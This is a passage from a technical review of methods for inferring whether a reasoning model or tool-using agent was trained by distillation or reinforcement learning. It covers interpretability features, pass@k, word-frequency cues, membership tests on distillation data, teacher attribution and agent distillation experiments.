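Low recovery would be even weaker evidence of how a checkpoint was trained. QwQ-32B went through direct RL, yet its score is almost the same as the distilled 32B model's. An inspector who took 20% as a sign of distillation would be right about part of QwQ's history but miss the RL that followed. Comparing QwQ with the checkpoint from just before its RL stage might isolate the effect of that stage, but the study compared it only with the original base model.

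### Features that one model has and another lacks

A different approach looks for features that training added. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two or more models at once. Each feature has a separate vector for rebuilding each model's activations, and the vector is longer for a model in which the feature plays a larger part. Researchers compare the lengths with a score called the normalized relative norm:

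$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\|d_{\text{trained}}\|_1}{\|d_{\text{source}}\|_1 + \|d_{\text{trained}}\|_1}$$

Here *d* is the feature's vector in each model, and its length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A feature with length 3 in the trained model and 1 in the source checkpoint scores 0.75. Shared features score about 0.5, and features found only in the trained model score 1.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three R1-Distill-Qwen models and their base models. The training text was half DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces and half general text. The distilled and base models shared most features. Features specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, where a model doubts its own reasoning, and some for checking a calculation. The 14B pair had a higher average score than the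 1.5B and 7B pairs, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own.

Some of these features affect what the model writes. When Baek and Tegmark strengthened a self-reflection feature, a distilled model's answer to a question asking which number follows 1, 2, 3 grew from 289 words to 970. Strengthening a deduction feature shortened another answer from 842 words to 461. Switching off features active on words such as "Wait" made those words less likely in the distilled models but had little effect on the base models. The choice of features partly explains this difference, because the researchers switched off only those with scores above 0.5, which contribute more to the distilled model.

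The study didn't include an RL-trained model, so it can't show whether these features are specific to distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT, also learned to question and recheck its own work. A self-reflection feature in an unknown model would therefore be consistent with either RL or distillation.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, using either GRPO or SFT on correct answers from a larger Qwen model. SFT produced many features with scores above 0.8, while RL produced few. The same pattern appeared in a crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models together, and in a repeat of the experiment with a Llama model.

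The features also developed differently. At each of five checkpoints per run, the researchers listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Many of the SFT features appeared early and stayed on the list, while the RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may not number their features the same way. If RL adds few distinctive features, the top 50 may also include many nearly tied features whose order is mostly noise.

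Among the feature studies, this one matches RL and trace distillation most closely, but it used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for RL, a factor of 50. Larger steps would probably produce more distinctive features whatever the training method. Repeating SFT at the lower rate would show how much of the difference remains. Until then, a large number of new features is better evidence of a large change than of distillation.

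Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind RL's gains on subjects other than maths. Using questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, they found 50 such features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Strengthening them in the base models led to correct answers on 13% to 56%. RL's gains seem to depend partly on features the base model already has, which fits the conclusion of Venhoff and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues chose the features by comparing RL with the base model, so SFT might strengthen some of the same ones.

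### Formatting features in an RL model

RL strengthens some features that have little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) used one autoencoder to follow the same features through 13 GRPO checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in late layers. RL strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, LaTeX markers and breaks between steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in the problem.

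They then added the strengthened features to the source model without training it. The strict score counts an answer only if it is correct and inside the required tags.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers in the required tags |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Source model with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when the researchers scored answers without requiring the tags, so this short RL run had mostly taught the model to format its answers for the grader. Another 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy without the tag requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%.

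An inspector who found strong formatting features might suspect that an automatic grader had shaped the model, but the features would not show whether the grader had scored this model's answers or a teacher's. A teacher trained with that grader would write its answers in the same format, and a student could learn that format through SFT. Du and colleagues did not compare RL with SFT.

### Attention heads and the connections between layers

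In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They estimated which heads mattered for maths problems before and after training, and called a head emergent if it mattered only afterwards.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT on reasoning traces produced many emergent attention heads. About half had appeared by step 100, and most were still there at the end. GRPO produced fewer, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. This resembles the crosscoder study's findings, but it did not hold for a small Llama model, where GRPO produced many emergent heads after step 500. Park and colleagues describe the Llama result as closer to SFT and suggest that the model started with weaker maths skills. A test based on the number of emergent heads would probably misclassify this RL model as distilled.

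It is also unclear how much the emergent heads matter. Switching off a group of them in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Doing the same in the 7B model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

For a model with a mixed history, a more relevant comparison is between checkpoints just before and after RL. Zhang, Hao and colleagues examined four such pairs in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), although one pair used DPO instead of RL. They estimated how much removing each connection between a model's components would change its loss. In one pair, another group had trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO.

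After GRPO, the average importance of a connection was 6% to 24% higher, depending on the maths benchmark and the length of text analyzed. Importance was also less concentrated in a few connections. The two other RL pairs mostly changed in the same way. In the DPO pair, average importance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but importance also became less concentrated by one of the study's measures.

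This suggests that RL can leave a measurable change even in a distilled model. To detect it, an inspector would need the checkpoint from just before RL, which a developer may not have released. Zhang and colleagues also did not give R1-Distill-Qwen-7B further SFT for comparison, so more training of any kind might have had the same effect.

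## Differences in what the models write

An inspector who can't obtain a model's weights may still be able to study its answers. Some services also report the probability a model gave to each token it wrote, which makes further tests possible. This evidence could support three separate claims:

- A teacher's text was part of the model's training.
- The teacher was a particular model, such as DeepSeek-R1.
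- The model had no RL of its own.

Evidence that a model was distilled doesn't establish that it wasn't also trained with RL, because a developer can distill a model and then apply RL to it. The tests for these two claims also need different kinds of access.

| What the test looks at | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Range of problems solved, variety of solutions | Hundreds of answers per problem from the model and its source checkpoint, and a way to check them |
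| Choice of words | A sample of answers, preferably from the source checkpoint too |
| Whether a question was in the distillation data | The question, and the probability of each token in the model's answer |
| Which model was the teacher | Probabilities for the same text from the model, its source checkpoint and each candidate teacher |

### The range of problems a model can solve

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

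$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A benchmark score is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the two scores rank a pair of models differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of solving question 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
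| Chance of solving question 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.601 | 0.5 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.845 | 1.0 |

Model A is more accurate, but even with 256 attempts it has only a 54% chance of solving the third question.

RL often makes a model more like model A. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' lead. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL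 model did so for 23 of 25.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, had higher pass@k scores than its base model. The study concludes that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL makes existing ones more likely. If so, an inspector could treat a rise in pass@256 over the source checkpoint as a sign of distillation.

Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast in smaller models. RL barely changed the pass@256 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, which went from 97.2% to 97.0%, although scores that high leave little room for improvement. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 21 of 30 problems (70.0%) within 256 attempts, while the same base model solved 17 (56.7%). Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score.

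They then trained their own student on a teacher's correct answers, using only questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. The student became more accurate, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as *k* grew. The effect on difficult questions was also closer to RL's. The base model had solved 18 of the MATH-500 questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training, the number of these that each model never solved was:

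| Training | Questions no longer solved |
|---|---|
| RL | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | 2 of 18 |
| Distillation on questions the base model could solve | 7 of 18 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. The amount of text could also matter, since their student learned from at most 30,000 answers and DeepSeek's learned from about 800,000. Under either explanation, a model can learn from a teacher without its pass@256 rising.

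A rise in pass@256 doesn't rule out RL either. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary RL mostly trains on problems where pass@256 can't improve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can only narrow the model's range of answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

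The total hides movement in both directions. Some problems that the base model had never solved became solvable during RL, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers, so this presumably needs an algorithm that can learn from failures alone.)

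*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RL could make a problem newly solvable. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, a full attempt succeeds 0.08% of the time, and 256 attempts have only an 18% chance of including a success. If RL on easier problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, a full attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success.

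The outcome therefore depends a good deal on the starting model and the problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer is present but less common. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that RL may produce new behavior on problems near the edge of what the base model can solve.

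A developer can also use a teacher and RL together. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limits and then applies RL. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. An inspector who correctly took the higher pass@256 as a sign of a teacher would still be wrong to conclude that the model had no RL.

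### The variety of solutions

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model has one way of solving it or twenty. To count different solutions, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers to each problem and grouped them by how much their texts overlapped. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for 1.5-billion-weight models on AIME 2024 and 7-billion-weight models on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

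| Training | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | HumanEval, correct | HumanEval, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| R1 distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| R1 distillation, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

RL reduced the variety of both correct and incorrect answers, while distillation increased the variety of correct ones. This difference would help an inspector tell purely RL-trained models from distilled ones. Part of it probably comes from accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce different correct solutions. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers from each model would remove this effect.

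The variety of incorrect answers is a less consistent guide. Distillation barely reduced it on AIME but cut it by 85% on HumanEval. A high number of different correct solutions doesn't rule out RL, because on AIME the model that went through RL after distillation had as many as the model that was only distilled.

Matsutani and colleagues also compared individual sentences. They sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 groups by meaning and ranked the groups by how often each model used them. After RL, usage fell about 2.5 times as fast down the ranking as before, and after distillation it fell about a third as fast. So the RL models relied on a few kinds of sentence, while the distilled models spread their reasoning over many. Distilled models also tend to write much longer answers, which could explain some of this spread.

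### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models, using the models' answers to MATH-500 problems.

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RL from a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
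| SFT on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL applied to a model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The cutoff for counting a model appears to be 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in the top row and 0.5 in the row below. Using the same cutoff for both rows would barely change the contrast. A cutoff of 0.5 would give 0 of 18 and 13 of 14, and 0.05 would give 1 of 18 and 14 of 14.

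Two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B show how much RL and distilled models can differ in their use of "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by RL alone, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, roughly 1,900 times as often. Kim and colleagues likewise found that their RL models used fewer words like "wait" than the base models did.

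The word "wait" is weak evidence of distillation if the base model already writes it. In OLMo 3, its frequency rose from 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pre-training to 4.03 in mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. The base model of Xiaomi's MiMo family writes it 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and four Qwen3.5 base models write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times.

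RL can then make "wait" more common. Applying RL directly to the OLMo 3 and MiMo base models raised the rates to 12.68 and 6.62. Both resulting models write "wait" more often than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although neither went through a separate distillation stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also used words like this several times more often as its RL progressed, but its base model had been trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

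An inspector who sees only the finished model can therefore infer that its training probably included reasoning text, but not at which stage. If the source checkpoint does not write the word, later training on traces becomes much more likely. Even then, the word does not rule out RL. QwQ-32B, which went through RL after learning from reasoning demonstrations, writes it 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens.

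The absence of "wait" is also weak evidence against distillation. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen maths model on 512 traces containing sentences that opened with "wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in about 3 million tokens. A distilled model may also pick up a different habit from its teacher. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from answers by a later version of DeepSeek-R1, rarely writes "wait" but opens sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens.

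Word counts also depend on how the inspector samples the answers. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the rate in the final RL-trained OLMo 3 model from about 12 to 76.5, while its base model stayed near 5. The inspector would need to sample any reference models with the same settings as the model under inspection.

### Testing whether a question was in the distillation data

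Token probabilities allow a more specific test. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, try to determine whether a given question was among those a student learned from. The inspector has the question but not the teacher's answer. Distilled models tend to be more certain of their words when they answer a question from their training data, especially near the beginning. The test measures this certainty:

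1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. The inspector records the probability $p_i$ of each of the first 300 tokens.
3. For each token, the inspector calculates how far the probability falls below 1 and raises the shortfall to the power 0.6.
4. The score is the average over the *E* tokens with a probability below 1.
5. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the test labels the question as part of the distillation data.

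As a formula, the score is:

$$S = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{300} (1 - p_i)^{0.6}$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.58.

Zhang and colleagues trained students on three small public datasets and held back a fifth of the questions in each for comparison. They report the AUC, the chance that a random training question scores lower than a random held-back one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

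| Distillation data | Teacher | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Gemini | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.918 |
| LIMO | QwQ-32B and others | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.728 |
| S1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.617 | 0.562 | 0.649 |

The test did best on the 32B student trained on S1, where it caught 81.5% of the training questions and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the others. With a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 47%. At the 9.5% rate, an inspector who tried 1,000 questions that were not in the training data would wrongly flag about 95 of them. Setting the threshold also required 100 questions already known to be in or out of the training data, which an inspector of an unfamiliar model would not have.

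The results for DeepSeek-R1's traces are much closer to guessing. The AUC also depends on training settings. With S1 and the 7B student, it fell from 0.855 to 0.579 when training went through the data three times instead of five. Lowering the learning rate from the 1 × 10⁻⁵ used for the main results to 1 × 10⁻⁶ gave an AUC of 0.495, while raising it to 1 × 10⁻⁴ gave 0.956. DeepSeek's students went through their data only two or three times, but mostly at learning rates higher than 1 × 10⁻⁵. This makes it hard to predict how well the test would work on them, and Zhang and colleagues tried it only on students they had trained themselves.

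The test also assumes that the model learned from a teacher. SFT on human solutions might lead a model to assign equally high probabilities to its words. RL could also cause false alarms, because it tends to make a model's answers to its training questions less varied. Zhang and colleagues argue that RL and distillation leave different signals, and a method designed to detect RL training questions did no better than guessing on their distilled students. But they didn't run their own test on RL-trained models, and an inspector would need those results before treating a low score as evidence of a teacher.

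### Identifying the teacher

To find out where a distilled model's sentences come from, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compare it with both its teacher and the original student, meaning the source checkpoint. The method has four steps:

1. The distilled model answers new questions.
2. A program splits the answers into sentences.
3. All three models read the same text, and the program records the probability each one gives to every token.
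4. For each model, the program combines the probabilities of a sentence's tokens into a geometric mean. The means determine the sentence's category.

The geometric mean keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. If a sentence has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A sentence counts as shared if all three scores are within 0.1 of each other. Otherwise, its category depends on whether the gap between the teacher and the original student exceeds a second threshold, which the researchers set between 0.05 and 0.2 depending on the data. With that threshold at 0.1, some invented scores would give these results:

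| Original student | Teacher | Distilled model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Shared |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Student |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Boosted: distillation made it more likely, but teacher and student rate it about the same |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two other public distilled models. Teacher and boosted sentences together usually made up more than 70% of the text. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the model analyzes the question and plans its answer.

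To test whether the method can identify an unknown teacher, the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, the true teacher, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When they used gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, teacher sentences became the least common category and student sentences were relatively common. The paper is unclear about which students it tested. Its text describes a single Qwen3-4B student that the researchers trained, but its figure captions name two public students, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

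Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method with two candidate teachers and give no error rate. They say only that it can identify the teacher "to some extent". If the true teacher isn't among the candidates, one of the others will still fit best. Closely related teachers could be especially hard to separate, such as the finished R1 and the intermediate checkpoint that DeepSeek used to generate reasoning traces for its students.

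A weak original student can also make a candidate teacher look better than it should. After about 4,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's text quickly shifts to teacher sentences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its source checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can't handle texts much longer than that. Beyond that point, almost any capable reasoning model might give the text a higher probability than the original student does, even if it wasn't the teacher.

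The inspector also needs token probabilities from all three models for text the inspector supplies, and a company may not offer these probabilities for a closed model. If a model's origin is unknown, the inspector would first have to identify the source checkpoint.

A confident match would not rule out RL on the model itself, since a distilled model could keep producing many of its teacher's sentences after a later RL stage. The match might not even show that the model had a teacher. Two models trained separately with RL could both come to write more sentences that check a calculation, and the method would attribute those sentences to the candidate teacher if the original student assigned them low probability. Running the method on Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, with DeepSeek-R1 as a false candidate teacher, would show how often this happens.

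## Models trained on the records of agents

An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools and reading the results. Developers can train one with agentic RL, in which the model attempts tasks with tools and receives a reward based on the outcome, or with SFT on records of another agent's work. The choice of method may matter more for agents than for models that only reason, because an agent's actions affect what it reads next.

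### What an agent's record contains

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, describe a record as a repeated cycle of thought, action and observation. For example, an agent asked to total the March invoices in a folder might leave this record:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the March file | List the folder | Two files, one for February and one for March |
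| 2 | I can add up the totals | Sum the column "total" | Error: no such column |
| 3 | I should check the names | Print the header | date, client, amount |
| 4 | The column is "amount" | Sum the column "amount" | 4,310 |

The teacher writes the thoughts and actions, and the environment (here, the computer's file system and code interpreter) supplies the observations. The student learns to predict only what the teacher wrote. If $a_t$ is the thought and action at step *t*, and $h_t$ is the task plus everything that came before, the loss is:

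$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The observations are part of $h_t$, so the student reads them but isn't trained to produce them. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to train office agents for Alibaba, and also applies it to the user's messages and any changes the user makes to shared files.

Agentic RL ignores the same tokens. The probability of a whole record is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies, $P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$. The environment's part does not depend on the model's weights, so it disappears from the gradient:

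$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla \sum_t \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \log P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t) \right] = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

SFT and agentic RL differ in whose actions led to the observations. In SFT, every observation follows from something the teacher did, so if the student is inclined to open the February file, the record above doesn't show what would happen next. In agentic RL, the model opens the file, reads the wrong figures and gets a reward that reflects the result.

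Zou and colleagues calculate that reward from two scores between 0 and 1, one from a program that checks the files and one from a language model that judges the content. With equal weights, the reward is the square root of the product of the two scores. An attempt that scores 1 and 0.25 gets a reward of 0.5, and a zero on either score makes the reward 0. GRPO then compares whole attempts at the same task.

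SFT records can look enough like RL attempts that researchers sometimes use SFT as a stand-in for agentic RL. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on tool-call records built to resemble RL attempts. Unlike in RL, the model isn't trained on the results of its own actions.

### How errors compound

A student that copies records will eventually make a mistake its teacher did not make. It then faces a situation that the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem called compounding error.

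Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going off course at each step and can never recover. Its chance of completing 50 steps without going off course is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it also has a chance *r* of getting back on course at each later step, and ε is its chance of going off course, its chance of being on course after 50 steps is:

$$\frac{r}{\varepsilon + r} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}(1 - \varepsilon - r)^{50}$$

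| Chance of going off course per step | Chance of recovering per step | On course after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 36% |
| 1% | 0% | 61% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% |
| 2% | 30% | 94% |

Longer tasks are disproportionately harder. If every step after the first mistake is wrong, an agent with a 2% error rate averages about one wrong step in a 10-step task but 19 in a 50-step task. In the 50-step task, even a 5% chance of recovering at each step helps more than halving the error rate.

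Developers can train on records in which the agent recovers from an error. Zou and colleagues keep attempts where the agent ran into a tool error, fixed it and finished the task. But these records show recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, and the student may make different ones. Unless the developer excludes the faulty action from the loss, the student also learns to make the original mistake.

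On-policy distillation addresses this problem more directly, since the student acts and the teacher gives feedback on the situations the student reaches. But *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew with each turn of a task. The paper argues that the student's errors lead it into situations where the teacher's guidance is unreliable. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion weights ended up solving only 0.3% of household tasks. When training started with short stretches of each task and gradually lengthened them, the same student solved about 24%.

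### Agent distillation in practice

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on records from a 32-billion-weight teacher that could search Wikipedia and run code. The teacher answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 maths questions, and the researchers discarded records with wrong answers. For comparison, they trained other students on the teacher's ordinary written reasoning.

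On average across eight tests, the 0.5B agent matched a 1.5B student trained on written reasoning, and the 3B agent outperformed a 7B student trained that way. The advantage was clearest on tests that differed from the training questions. The agents also had help at test time, when the full method generated eight possible actions at each step, dropped those that failed to run and chose the most common result among the rest. This prevents some mistakes but doesn't show whether the agents learned to recover from them.

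The teacher was a general instruction-tuned model prompted to act as an agent. A distilled agent may therefore have no agentic RL in its own training or its teacher's.

In the larger-scale *Cowork-Gym*, Zou and colleagues collected 77,729 records, kept 17,312 for SFT and then applied RL in 2,873 simulated work environments. Their 27B model's average score on six agent benchmarks rose from 54.8 to 61.2. A 9B model's pass rate also rose, from 15.5% to 24.5%, with a harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) that did not appear in the training records. These results don't show how much SFT and RL each contributed, because the finished models went through both.

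They also used on-policy distillation to train a fresh copy of the base model from an SFT teacher. The copy gained about 80% as much as the teacher on a test of reliable task completion and scored 4.5 points higher than the teacher on GPQA Diamond. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on its own text helps it keep its old abilities.

### Agentic RL and copying from the same base

A search for experiments that train the same base model by both reinforcement learning and distillation found only one close match, in *TCOD*. Wang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves through a house and handles objects, with a limit of 30 steps per task. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B teacher on the game with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students, apparently from the same starting checkpoint, either by SFT on the teacher's successful records or by on-policy distillation.

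| Qwen2.5-7B | Success, familiar rooms | Success, new rooms | Average steps, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3% | 9.0% | 28.3 |
| Agentic RL (the teacher) | 85.7% | 76.9% | 10.6 |
| SFT on the teacher's records | 54.3% | 48.7% | 18.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 75.4% | 72.1% | 13.2 |

The SFT student scored 31 points below the RL-trained teacher in familiar rooms, but in the maths experiment by Kim and colleagues, SFT on an RL-trained model's correct answers almost closed the gap. Either compounding error or the training data could explain the difference. The ALFWorld student went through its records only twice and saw no tasks that the teacher had failed, so more records might have helped.

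In new rooms, the SFT student and the RL model each lost about 10% of their success rate, while the on-policy student lost about 4%. The SFT student's higher step count comes mostly from its failures. Assuming every failed attempt ran to the 30-step limit, successful attempts took about 7 steps for the RL model and 10 for the SFT student.

The researchers also tested the models on 121 tasks that the teacher had failed to solve in ten attempts. This time the teacher solved 8, the SFT student 10 and the on-policy student 16. Choosing tasks by the teacher's failures puts the teacher at a disadvantage, so these results don't show that the students generalize better.

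### What happens when the tools change names

Success rates don't show whether a student understands its tools or has memorized how the teacher called them. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by renaming the actions in 16 environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another, while keeping written descriptions of what each action does. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after SFT on agent records, with the two renamed versions averaged.

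| Environment | Before SFT, original names | Before SFT, new names | After SFT, original names | After SFT, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |

In ALFWorld, SFT helped slightly with the original names but made the model worse with new ones. In WebShop, nearly all of the gain remained with the new names, but AgentLM-14B, an older model with the same kind of training, fell from 61.2 to below 5.

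A copying agent can recover poorly from its mistakes. When the researchers renamed WebShop's "click" action to "press", one agent kept writing "click" even though the environment kept listing the valid actions. Untrained models almost never used the old names. When ALFWorld offered both an old and a new name for the same action, untrained models used both about equally, while AgentLM-13B used the old name about 15 times as often as the new one.

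An agent that keeps using an action's old name has probably trained with the old interface, but this doesn't show which training method was used. Gu and colleagues did not test RL-trained agents, which also see the same names repeatedly. Renaming the actions for the RL-trained teacher and the SFT student from *TCOD* would be a useful next step.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares training methods on unfamiliar tools. SFT on a public tool-use dataset slightly lowered a 9B Qwen model's score on one part of a new benchmark, while a method that added preference training raised its scores on both parts. That method isn't agentic RL, because it trains on expert records rather than the model's own attempts.

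### Weight changes in agents

There are few measurements of how agent training changes the weights. Yu and colleagues examined a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained on ALFWorld by on-policy distillation with a version of *TCOD* in which the teacher plays the opening steps. The distillation left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, with a relative update norm of 0.063% and a stable rank of 13.5. These figures are close to those for DeepScaleR, the maths model trained by direct RL.

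The training settings could explain much of this sparsity. *TCOD* lists 250 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, the weight of about 0.02 in the earlier rounding example needed roughly 3,700 steps in random directions before its bfloat16 value changed. Any kind of training with these settings would probably leave most weights of that size unchanged.

Hu and colleagues found that agentic RL changed 0.70% of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's bfloat16 weights per step, slightly more than other kinds of RL. That figure can't be compared with the 81.4% above, which covers a whole training run. After 250 steps, 17% of the weights would remain untouched if each step changed a random 0.70%, and 99.3% would if every step changed the same ones. The actual share is likely somewhere in between, since in a GRPO run of the same model, about three-quarters of the weights that changed at the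 tenth step had already changed in an earlier one.

A search found no study comparing the weight deltas from trace distillation and agentic RL on the same agent tasks. The Qwen2.5-7B models in *TCOD* would be good candidates for such a comparison.

### Habits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up more from its teacher than skill at the task. Some of this is ordinary imitation, such as learning to list the files at the start of every task. But a student can also acquire a trait that never appears in its training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They found that students trained on a teacher's number sequences could acquire its preferences, mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

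A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where η sets the step size. Its overlap with the teacher's change is:

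$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

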